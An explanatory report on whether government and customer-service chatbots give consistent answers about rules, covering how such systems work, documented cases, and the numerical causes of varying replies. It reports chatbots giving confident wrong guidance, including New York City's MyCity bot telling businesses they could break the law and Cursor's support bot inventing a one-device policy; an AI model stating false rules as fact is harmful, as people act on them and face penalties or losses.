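# Do Government and Customer-Service Chatbots Give the Same Answer Twice? Testing Answer Stability on Rules and Policies

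## What a stable answer is, and how these chatbots produce one

Public bodies and companies use chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in conversation, to tell people about rules, such as which benefits they can claim, when a tax payment is due, or whether they can get a fare back. In *Chatbots in consumer finance*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots and estimated that about 37 percent of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced that a chatbot that answers from official guidance was being released to everyone who uses the government's app.

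A person who asks one of these chatbots a question sees a single answer and cannot know what the next person will see. Answer stability is how consistently a chatbot gives the same substantive answer when someone asks the same question again, whatever the wording. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is how closely the chatbot's answers match the actual rule.

A shop in New York City may not refuse cash unless it has a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments*. Telephone, mail and internet sales are also exempt if the transaction takes place outside the store. Suppose a tester asks each of four chatbots ten times whether a shop in the city may refuse cash.

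| Chatbot | Its ten answers | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10 "no, it must take cash" | 100% | 100% |
| Always wrong | 10 "yes, it may refuse" | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed | 6 "no", 4 "yes" | 60% | 60% |
| Sometimes refuses | 7 "no", 3 "I can't help with that" | 70% | 70% |

The stability column follows *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which divides the number of times the most common answer appears by the number of times the question was asked. If 14 of 20 answers favor one side, stability is 70 percent.

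A chatbot that gives the same answer every time may be always right or always wrong, and the tester has to look up the rule to find out which. But low stability does limit accuracy. When a question has only one right answer, that answer can appear no more often than the most common answer, so the share of right answers can't exceed the stability figure. A chatbot with 60 percent stability on such a question is wrong or silent at least 40 percent of the time.

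Measurements of real models also show that a more stable model is not necessarily more accurate. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put 500 hard legal questions to three leading models of 2024, 20 times each, with the settings that add randomness turned down as far as possible. Claude 3.5 changed sides on 10.6 percent of the questions and GPT-4o on 43 percent, yet they agreed with the court's actual decision about equally often, 53 and 54 percent of the time. The models are now old and the figures are out of date. New York City's chatbot was faulted for both inaccuracy and inconsistency. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026) records that it told users they could refuse cash, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* (2025) described it as apparently unable to provide "accurate or consistent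 information".

### What counts as a different answer

Generative chatbots rarely produce the same sentences twice, and most of the variation is harmless. "No, city shops have to accept cash" and "Businesses in New York City may not turn away customers who pay in cash" would lead a shopkeeper to do the same thing. A change is substantive if it would lead the person to act differently or to believe something different about what they owe or may claim. A short addition can therefore matter more than a complete rewrite. If only one of two answers mentions the exception for shops with a cash-to-card machine, a shopkeeper who owns such a machine has received two different answers, even if both begin with "no".

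Refusals should be counted too. If they were left out, the sometimes-refuses chatbot would score 100 percent on both measures, even though only seven of the ten shopkeepers who asked it the same thing learned the rule. The other three were not misled, but they must telephone, search or guess. The chatbot is unstable because it answers some people and refuses others. One that refused all ten times would be perfectly stable, and it might also be right to refuse, since the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) treats no answer as better than a misleading one where official guidance is thin.

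Published answer rates do not show whether a chatbot's answers are stable. In the website pilot of GOV.UK Chat, some users received no answer because of how they had phrased the question. The Government Digital Service then had the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and now reports that it answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. The remaining 12 percent could be a fixed set of questions that it never answers, which would be stable, or every question could fail about one time in eight. Only asking the same questions repeatedly can show which is the case, and the same applies to the 90 percent accuracy that the service reports.

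A run is one question asked once in a fresh session. The session has to be fresh because many chatbots carry earlier messages into the next reply, so if someone types a question twice in one conversation, the first exchange can affect the second answer. Drift is a change over days or weeks in the answers a chatbot tends to give. If the mixed chatbot splits six to four on Monday morning and six to four again a month later, it is inconsistent from run to run but has not drifted. If the split has become one to nine by then, the chatbot has drifted.

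### Scripted and generative chatbots

How much an answer can vary depends first on the kind of chatbot. Scripted chatbots, which the CFPB calls rule-based, return replies that a person wrote in advance. The user picks from a menu or types a message that the program searches for keywords, and a decision tree selects one of a limited set of replies. The same clicks lead to the same text until someone edits the script.

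The US Internal Revenue Service runs one of these chatbots for people with unpaid tax, and it shows that stable answers can still be poor. In March 2025, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) typed 53 terms into its search box. For 44 of them, the chatbot either didn't recognize the term or gave an insufficient reply, according to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced lines of programming code. Auditors also found faults, including dead links, in 29 of the 206 menu paths they followed. Nothing in the design would make these failures intermittent, so they were easy to list and then repair.

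Generative chatbots compose a new reply to each question. They use a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. This lets them handle questions that nobody foresaw, in wording that no keyword list contains. But nobody reads the reply before the user does, and the next user to ask the same question may get a different one.

### The path of a question through a generative chatbot

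The language model is only one part of these chatbots. GOV.UK Chat is a good example because its builders have published how it works. It handles a question roughly as follows.

The chatbot first runs the question through an input filter. *GOV.UK Chat*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a filter that searches the text for patterns that look like an email address, a telephone number or a bank card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. Because this check matches fixed patterns, identical text always gets the same result, but two users with the same question can get different results if one of them includes a phone number. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a further check for attempts to trick the system, in which the program sends the question to a language model that returns "pass" or "fail". A borderline question may pass this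 check once and fail it the next time.

A language model then sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that official guidance can answer. The chatbot handles each type differently. The model could plausibly class "Can I stop taking cash in my shop?" as a request for advice or as a question about the rules, and if it classes the question differently the second time, every later step differs too.

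The retrieval step then searches a document collection and passes the best-matching passages to the model. GOV.UK Chat splits about 100,000 pages into some 700,000 pieces, finds the pieces closest in meaning to the question, and re-ranks them to favor current and authoritative pages. Rephrasing the question can bring up different passages, and so can asking it later, because the system updates its search index whenever an editor publishes or changes a page. If the passage with the exception about cash-to-card machines isn't retrieved, the model has to answer without it.

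The program now combines the question, the retrieved passages and the system prompt into a single long text for the model. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before each question and the user does not see. GOV.UK Chat's instructions require the model to rely only on the government's guidance. An operator who rewrites a sentence of the system prompt, or moves to a newer model, can change the answers to thousands of questions at once.

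From this text the model generates its reply one word (or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. Most of these choices affect only style. But suppose "No" and "Yes" are both reasonably likely first words in a reply about whether shops may refuse cash. If the model picks "Yes", it will most likely go on to explain why shops may refuse cash, and the reply will usually be as fluent and confident as one that began with "No".

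An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. In GOV.UK Chat, the filter is another call to a language model, which compares the reply with a list of forbidden kinds of content and blocks it if it finds a match. The team added the filter after testers provoked replies that better instructions could not prevent. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's decision record, lists false positives, or acceptable answers that the filter blocks, as a drawback. The sometimes-refuses chatbot in the table could therefore be the always-right one with a filter that blocks too much. A user could not distinguish this from a model that itself sometimes refuses, although the two faults need different fixes.

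Small error rates add up along this path. Suppose, for illustration, that the input check, the sorting step and the output filter each wrongly stop a good question on 2 percent of runs, independently. The chance of getting through all three is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94 percent. About 6 in 100 good questions would then get no answer, even if the model's replies never varied.

### Stored replies

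Some operators add a cache, which stores earlier replies. When a new question is similar enough to an old one, the program returns the old reply without running the model again. Operators usually do this to save money and time, though AWS's *Lower cost and latency for AI using Amazon ElastiCache*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, also lists better consistency among the benefits. A cache does make answers more consistent, but if the stored reply is one of the mixed chatbot's four wrong ones, everyone who asks gets the wrong answer until that reply expires.

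Questions that look similar can also differ in meaning. For example, a question about refusing cash in a shop shares most of its words with one about refusing cash for online orders, but the answers are opposite. AWS ran nearly 64,000 chatbot questions and paraphrases through such a cache and found that 7 to 9 percent of the reused replies did not answer the user's question, at every similarity threshold from 0.75 to 0.99. Raising the threshold greatly reduced the number of reused replies but barely lowered their error rate. A cache may also give the same reply to people whose circumstances differ, unless the operator keeps separate stores for different groups of users.

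For policies and documentation, AWS's *Best practices* recommends storing replies for 24 hours and warns that keeping them longer raises the risk of outdated ones. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) examined 396 confirmed changes to web content and found that 34.3 percent affected whether the answer was correct, so most changes leave a stored reply correct.

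A cache can mislead a tester. If someone asks a question 20 times in one afternoon and gets 20 identical replies, the chatbot may be very stable, or the cache may have returned one stored reply 20 times.

### Why rules are a hard case

Many questions can reasonably be answered in more than one way. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their legal questions from appeals on which the judges had disagreed, and a legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found the reasoning sound on both sides. The cash question is different because a question about a rule usually has one right answer. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, points out that even when there is one right answer, a model is not guaranteed to give it every time.

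The one right answer still depends on facts that people leave out when they ask. "New York" may mean the city or the state. Gleason and DeWitz (2026), in *Cash is Back*, date the city's ban on refusing cash to 2020 and the statewide one to 21 March 2026, so the answer changed that day for a shop elsewhere in the state with no local rule. A chatbot asked whether such a shop could refuse cash should have said "yes" in February and "no" in April, and giving the same answer in both months would have been wrong in one of them. The answer also depends on the note offered, because the state measure, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), lets shops refuse notes above twenty dollars. When a question leaves such facts open, the model has to ask for them or fill them in, and it may fill them in differently on each run, so some apparent instability comes from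 the question.

People also act on the answers they get. The Assembly's text sets a penalty of up to $1,000 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and TIGTA warns that a poor chatbot answer could lead a taxpayer to file an inaccurate return. Differing answers also raise a question of fairness. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that explanations of warranty cover or insurance terms should be the same however customers phrase the question and whoever they are. GOV.UK Chat links to its sources and reminds users to check them. This helps users who check, but those who trust the reply have little reason to, because nothing in a wrong answer shows that the previous person received the right one.

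## Documented cases of wrong and shifting guidance

New York City's chatbot for business owners told one reporter that landlords must accept housing vouchers, but told ten of the reporter's colleagues that landlords don't have to. It is the main case here because journalists and auditors tested it several times in 2024 and 2025. An airline's website chatbot, a software company's support bot and the US tax agency's scripted chatbot also gave people bad guidance, but there is almost no record of anyone asking them the same question twice.

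### The MyCity chatbot in spring 2024

The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 as a pilot on its MyCity website. In its announcement, the New York City Mayor's Office (2023) promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", and a small note added that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content".

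Reporters from The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, asked New York City's AI chatbot questions a landlord or shopkeeper might ask. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) is a repost of their investigation, which first appeared on 29 March 2024. The chatbot wrongly answered that landlords could turn away tenants on rental assistance, that a restaurant could go cash-free, that employers could take their workers' tips, and that funeral businesses could conceal their prices. When Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, tried the chatbot, it wrongly told her that a landlord may lock out a tenant and that there are no limits on residential rents. The reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages.

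For most of these questions the reporters published a single reply, which is enough to show that the chatbot could be wrong but not how often. They reported more than one reply only for the question about vouchers. A New York City landlord may not reject tenants because they pay with a housing voucher, apart from a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. At one point the chatbot gave a reporter the right answer, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one.

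If those eleven answers came from one unchanged chatbot, it gave the same wrong answer ten times, for a stability of 91 percent and an accuracy of 9 percent. Nearly every landlord who asked would have received the same bad advice. But The Markup did not publish when each run took place. The one right answer may have been a rare result from a chatbot that usually got the question wrong, or the city may have changed something between that run and the other ten.

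The business news site Quartz soon asked the chatbot The Markup's rental-assistance question and got the opposite answer. Two weeks after the investigation appeared, the New York property website Brick Underground asked the same question and got no answer (*We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions*, 2024).

| Who asked | When | Must landlords accept... | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Markup reporter | By 29 March 2024 | housing vouchers? | Yes |
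| Ten Markup staff members | By 29 March 2024 | housing vouchers? | No, ten times |
| The Markup | By 29 March 2024 | tenants on rental assistance? | No |
| Quartz | After The Markup's article | tenants on rental assistance? | Yes |
| Brick Underground | 11 April 2024 | vouchers or rental assistance? | It didn't know |

"Yes" is the right answer for most landlords, although a complete answer would mention the exception for small buildings. A landlord could therefore have received a right answer, a wrong one or none, depending on when they asked and on luck. The table can't show which of these caused the differences. Quartz may have asked after a quick fix, or it may have received the less common answer from an unchanged chatbot.

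The last row looks more like a deliberate change. Brick Underground also asked 13 questions that renters had sent it over the previous two years, opening a new window for each, and the chatbot declined all 13. By then, a deputy mayor had said that the chatbot was meant only for business questions. The website also asked ten general questions about the services landlords must provide and counted two correct answers. In another answer, which was partly wrong, the chatbot put the minimum overnight temperature for a heated apartment at 55°F, when the housing code requires 62°F. Each question seems to have been asked only once, so the 13 refusals show a pattern across questions but not whether the chatbot would refuse the same question again.

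The clearest repeat test of 2024 appears in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*. Patrick Tyrrell, a tenant attorney, had asked New York City's chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and he posted a screenshot of its reply, a firm "no". Reporters then asked the chatbot his exact question twice, and both replies differed drastically from the one he had received. One included the phrases "an AI language model" and "not a lawyer", which the reporters had not seen in any earlier answer.

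The reporters suspected that the city was changing the chatbot, and the new phrases fit a silent update, meaning a change to the model, its instructions or its settings that users aren't told about. But two replies can't establish that, because a chatbot that adds "not a lawyer" to one answer in twenty could have produced both without any update. The city did change the chatbot's page. Within days of the first article, it had put up a more prominent notice that called the chatbot "a beta product" and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. Yet when The Markup asked whether it could use the bot for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes.

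The city's replies addressed the errors but not the variation. A spokesperson for its technology office said that the pilot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers" and would improve. Mayor Eric Adams said that he had given the whole article to the team to fix the errors, and his chief adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved over time. But if the chatbot can answer the same question differently, a team member who retries a question from the article may happen to get a right answer and conclude that someone has fixed the error.

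### The Comptroller's repeat tests in 2025

The city kept the chatbot running, and in March 2025 it added content from 311, the city's general information service. The New York City Comptroller, who audits city agencies, then tested the chatbot for an audit published on 30 December 2025. The auditors asked about ordinary government procedures, repeated questions that the press had found it answered incorrectly, and tried languages other than English.

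For one question, they posed as a restaurant owner and asked whether they could "dispose of my trash 5 ft away from my property line". The chatbot replied that it had no information on that because its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. When they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer.

Trash disposal is a New York City government topic. A plausible explanation is that a sorting step like GOV.UK Chat's classed the question as outside the chatbot's scope on the first run and inside it on the second. The refusal looks like a stock reply. Brick Underground received nearly the same sentence in April 2024, except that the limit was then "opening or operating a business", so the city probably edited the text when it widened the chatbot's scope. The city published little about how the chatbot worked, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

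The trash question is stronger evidence than anything from 2024, because the auditors give its exact wording and the two outcomes are clearly different. But the auditors don't report how long they waited before asking again, or whether they opened a new session to keep the first exchange from influencing the second reply. They also don't reproduce the detailed answer, so readers can't check whether it was right.

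Small changes in the text also seemed to matter. "Any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" got no informative answer, while "any summer camp park program for 5 year old kid" got a detailed one. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the replies. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language might therefore get worse service. The concern is reasonable, since a clerk would have understood either version of the summer camp question.

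The summer camp example is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the chatbot could change its answer to the trash question even when the wording stayed the same. The auditors do not say how many times they tried each word order. If they tried each one once, the better answer may have come from chance. They would have needed to ask both versions several times to find out. Nine detailed answers out of ten for one word order and one out of ten for the other would point to the wording. Five out of ten for each would point to ordinary run-to-run inconsistency, meaning different substantive answers to an identical question while nothing in the system has changed.

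### The city's defense and the shutdown

Officials at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation acknowledged the inconsistencies and said that because the chatbot was "generative AI", its information might not always be consistent. The auditors accepted that this might be true but said AI systems should still be reliable and consistent across various circumstances. They cited the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

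The city's explanation justifies differences in phrasing, which do no harm. It doesn't justify refusing to advise one restaurant owner and then advising the next, or explain why this chatbot was so unstable. All the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested on legal questions were generative, yet one reversed its answers about four times as often as another. An operator can choose a steadier model and measure the finished chatbot's stability before releasing it to the public. The auditors' reply is also limited, because the NIST framework is voluntary and a general call for consistency doesn't specify how many differing answers are too many.

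The auditors thought the chatbot's responses might also vary because the office kept updating its underlying data, an explanation the city had not given. An update could explain an answer that changed from one month to the next. It is less likely to explain why the chatbot refused to answer a question and then answered the same question in detail, unless the auditors waited a long time before asking again.

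The dispute also showed how easily an operator can miss this kind of fault. The office produced weekly reports on the chatbot, and the auditors said the one for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses. The audit isn't entirely clear on this, because it also lists "inconsistent or inaccurate responses" among the problems in the July and August reports. People asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in those two months, but only 70 respondents clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", and 50 of those ratings were negative. These ratings can show that someone disliked an answer, but not that someone else got a different one.

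One of the auditors' seven recommendations was that the office run structured tests for flaws such as inaccurate or inconsistent responses. The office disagreed with all seven. It said that it already did such testing and that the chatbot was highly accurate, a claim the auditors disputed. As proof, it supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had tested for inconsistent answers or how often testing took place.

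Early in 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while he looked for ways to close a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice on its page that the "beta test has ended", as The Markup reported. Mamdani's stated reasons were cost and usefulness, so the shutdown isn't evidence about answer stability, but nobody can now repeat the auditors' questions or fill the gaps in their account.

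### Moffatt v. Air Canada

At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner whose department launched MyCity's business chatbot, alluded to an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to a recording that The Markup described.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices that the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes part of the chatbot's reply from a screenshot. According to the reply, customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the date their ticket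 was issued.

The rule on the airline's own web page was different, and didn't let customers claim the reduced rate after completing their travel. The chatbot's reply linked to that page. Moffatt relied on the reply, bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023 one of its representatives conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

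Moffatt took Air Canada to the tribunal, which treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Under that doctrine, a business must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, and it owes damages if a customer reasonably relies on a careless misstatement and loses money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came "from a static page or a chatbot".

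Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Many organizations use chatbot disclaimers to ask people to do this. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference it calculated between the price paid and the bereavement fares. With interest and fees, the total was 812.02 dollars. The ruling concerned a company and its customer, and liability may work differently for a public body.

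The tribunal did not find that Air Canada's chatbot had made things up. The airline gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot, and Rivers didn't need any, since the airline would have been responsible either way. People still often cite the case as an example of AI making things up. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that a technology executive listed it among "hallucinating AI chatbots", which produce false statements that sound convincing.

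Whether other customers would have got the same answer, though, depends on the kind of chatbot. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and the airline expected to be able to correct the wording, so the chatbot quite possibly followed a script that contained a badly written reply. If so, every customer who reached the same point in the script got the same wrong answer until somebody edited it. If the chatbot was generative, Moffatt may have received an answer that few others saw. The evidence contains one conversation and one screenshot, with no sign that either side asked the chatbot again.

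The case documents another kind of inconsistency, between two sources of guidance from the same organization. A tester can find this by comparing the chatbot's answer with the page it links to, without repeating the question.

### Cursor's support bot

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool from Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam", an AI bot, replied by email that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature". eWeek quoted the email from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The reply spread quickly among programmers, and Goldman reported that some of them canceled their subscriptions.

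Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." He said that customers were free to use Cursor on multiple machines and that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He also said the company had changed how it secured login sessions and was checking whether this had caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report from The Register, adds that Truell later wrote on Hacker News that the company had refunded the user who raised the issue and now labeled AI replies in its email support. The company also fixed a fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, which had apparently caused the logouts.

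The Register also wrote that "some folks" who asked about the logouts had received this reply, so the bot seems to have given it more than once. Nobody has published how many customers asked or whether any of them got a different answer. A model that lacks the relevant document and keeps receiving the same complaint may well keep producing the same plausible explanation, so an invented rule is not necessarily a random error that another run would have avoided.

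Replies on Cursor's own forum complicate Truell's account. In a thread about the logouts, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a reply written on the company's behalf agrees that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time". It also says that the company wants to support people who own several machines, and it attributes the logouts to unintended effects of recent changes. A reply in another thread, *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, refers to "our system" and gives a third version. It says that having one computer at work and another at home is fine, and that using two devices at once is technically possible, but that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log one device out.

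The bot's rule was stricter than either forum reply, and Truell was right to disown it. Still, some limit on simultaneous use seems to have existed, or at least people answering for the company believed it did. It is unknown whether the bot had access to forum posts like these. A tester who asked it "Can I use Cursor on two computers?" would have had trouble scoring the answers, because the company's own replies differed on whether a person could use both at once. The tester would first have needed the company to state one rule in writing.

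Another customer had the opposite experience with Cursor's support. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of the healthcare AI startup Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that she had a persistent error that support never solved. Support sent her the same canned reply several times, which she thought was probably AI-generated. Her account is one person's recollection, but it illustrates that a consistent answer can still be useless.

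### The IRS collection chatbot

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found problems with 29 menu paths and 44 typed terms in the Internal Revenue Service's scripted chatbot. One reply, for example, linked to a tax form but gave no instructions for filling it in.

These are counts of different questions. The auditors had less need to repeat each one than New York's auditors did, because a chatbot that follows a fixed script should fail on the same questions every time. MyCity's answers to the trash question varied, so a single attempt could have counted as either a failure or a success.

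The scripted chatbot's English version had a box for typing keywords and questions, but its Spanish version didn't, so Spanish speakers could only choose from the menu. TIGTA wanted both versions to match so that taxpayers would receive fair and equitable treatment. Repeating the same questions in English would not have revealed this gap, because each version was consistent on its own.

The agency had not assessed the accuracy of its chat applications. The chatbot asked users two survey questions at the end of a session, but officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. After the auditors reported the problems, the agency agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations, said it had corrected the broken links and insufficient answers, and asked its supplier to let users type questions in the Spanish version.

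### Wrong once, wrong every time, or shifting

The recorded answers fall into three patterns, which call for different follow-up.

| Pattern | Cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong once | Moffatt's refund question; MyCity on funeral prices and tenant lockouts | One published reply to each question |
| Wrong every time | The IRS chatbot's failed keywords and menu paths | A fixed script, which should repeat its failures |
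| Shifting | MyCity on vouchers, withholding rent and restaurant trash | Different answers to the same question |

The label "wrong once" reflects the available evidence more than the chatbot's behavior. Moffatt's question would move to the second row if Air Canada's chatbot turned out to be scripted, and to the third if another customer produced a screenshot with the correct rule. Cursor's support bot falls between the first two rows, since several customers apparently received the invented rule but nobody has counted them. MyCity's answer on tips also falls there. It was wrong for both The Markup and Quartz, which is a reason to suspect a steady error, but two answers are far too few to prove one.

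The third row is short partly because few people check whether a chatbot's answers change. People who get a satisfactory answer have no reason to ask again, and those who get a wrong one usually find out too late to test the chatbot as it was that day. MyCity's shifting answers were discovered because ten colleagues asked it the same question, a lawyer posted his exchange where reporters could copy it, and auditors tried again after a refusal.

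## Why an identical question can get a different answer minutes later

New York City officials attributed their chatbot's inconsistency to its being "generative AI", which is correct but incomplete. A generative chatbot can decline to answer a question about restaurant trash and then answer it five minutes later, with the same model, instructions and documents. The program that runs the model picks words partly at random. Even when an operator turns the randomness off, the calculations behind each choice can produce slightly different results from one minute to the next.

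### From scores to words

At each step, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = e^(yᵢ/T) ÷ [e^(y₁/T) + e^(y₂/T) + … + e^(yₙ/T)]

Here yᵢ is the score of word i, n is the number of words in the vocabulary, e is about 2.718, and T is the temperature. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program then draws one word at random, so a word with a probability of 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten.

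Suppose a chatbot is asked whether a New York City shop may refuse cash, and its model gives "Yes" a score of 3, "No" a score of 2, and every other first word a score too low to matter. At temperature 1, the probability of "Yes" is e³ ÷ (e³ + e²), or 20.1 ÷ 27.5, which is 73 percent. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 13 and 12 would give the same result. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap.

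| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | Chance that two people get different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

### Why one word can settle the answer

Once the first word is "Yes", "shops may refuse" scores high and "shops must accept" scores low, so the rest of the reply agrees with the first word. Only one word out of perhaps a hundred was uncertain, but the two possible replies contradict each other throughout.

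Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, so the random word choice that decides the answer can come long before the first word the user sees. It might come, for instance, where the reasoning either includes or omits the exception for cash-to-card machines. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reasoning models are especially sensitive to small early differences because a tiny change in the first words can grow into a different line of reasoning.

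How often a question gets a different answer depends on the gap between the scores. At temperature 1, two people would get different answers about 1 percent of the time if the gap were five points, and half the time if the scores were tied. The Markup's eleven replies about housing vouchers, ten wrong and one right, are roughly what a gap of 2.3 points would produce, assuming the chatbot ran at temperature 1 and nobody changed it between replies. A chatbot can therefore answer consistently about most rules but split almost evenly between two answers on a few.

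### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical replies

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the program skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring word. The text still often differs between runs, although this rule should make it identical. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers when asked Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal questions repeatedly, even at its least random settings. Anthropic's *Glossary*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

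The cause is rounding. A computer stores a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits adds 1,000 and 4 to get 1,004, stores that as 1,000, and still has 1,000 after adding another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it stores as 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

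The order can depend on how many other people are using the server. Providers process many users' questions together in a batch, which is cheaper than handling them separately. The chip divides the work among its processors, and when the batch is small it may split each sum into more pieces to keep them all busy. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, although no information passes from one user's question to another's. Thinking Machines Lab found that a typical calculation gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row when the batch stayed the same, which showed that the main cause was not processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as engineers had often assumed.

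These rounding differences are tiny. They won't overturn a five-point lead for "Yes", but they can overturn a very small one. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because the program picks the top word however small its lead. Near-ties matter at higher temperatures too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared word probabilities across chips and batch sizes and found that probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

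Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or word fragments), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the lab did not measure whether any later difference changed the substance of the replies.

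The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. With this fix, which they call batch invariance, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the calculations ran more slowly. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported the same month that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, had adopted the approach.

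A later test checked whether conclusions changed as well as wording. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, gave models public documents about blood glucose meters and asked whether a device met a stated requirement, with "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine" as the possible verdicts. A rules chatbot does something similar with a passage of official guidance. Suzuki sent 70 such prompts five times each to an open-weight model on a private server, with eight senders working at once. Without batch invariance, the text varied on 58 prompts and the verdict on 5. With it, all five replies to each prompt were identical, and the run took 18 percent longer.

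That comparison changed only one setting, so it is the clearest evidence that other traffic can alter a verdict. The fix doesn't cover changes in hardware, though. When Suzuki moved the system to a different model of chip, the verdict changed on 30 of the 650 items whose prompts had stayed the same. An operator who rents a model from a provider usually can't see which chips it runs on.

### Repeated runs at temperature zero

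Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the variation before anyone had published the batch explanation in detail. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, the starting number for the random draws. Accuracy still varied by up to 15 percent between runs of the same model on the same questions.

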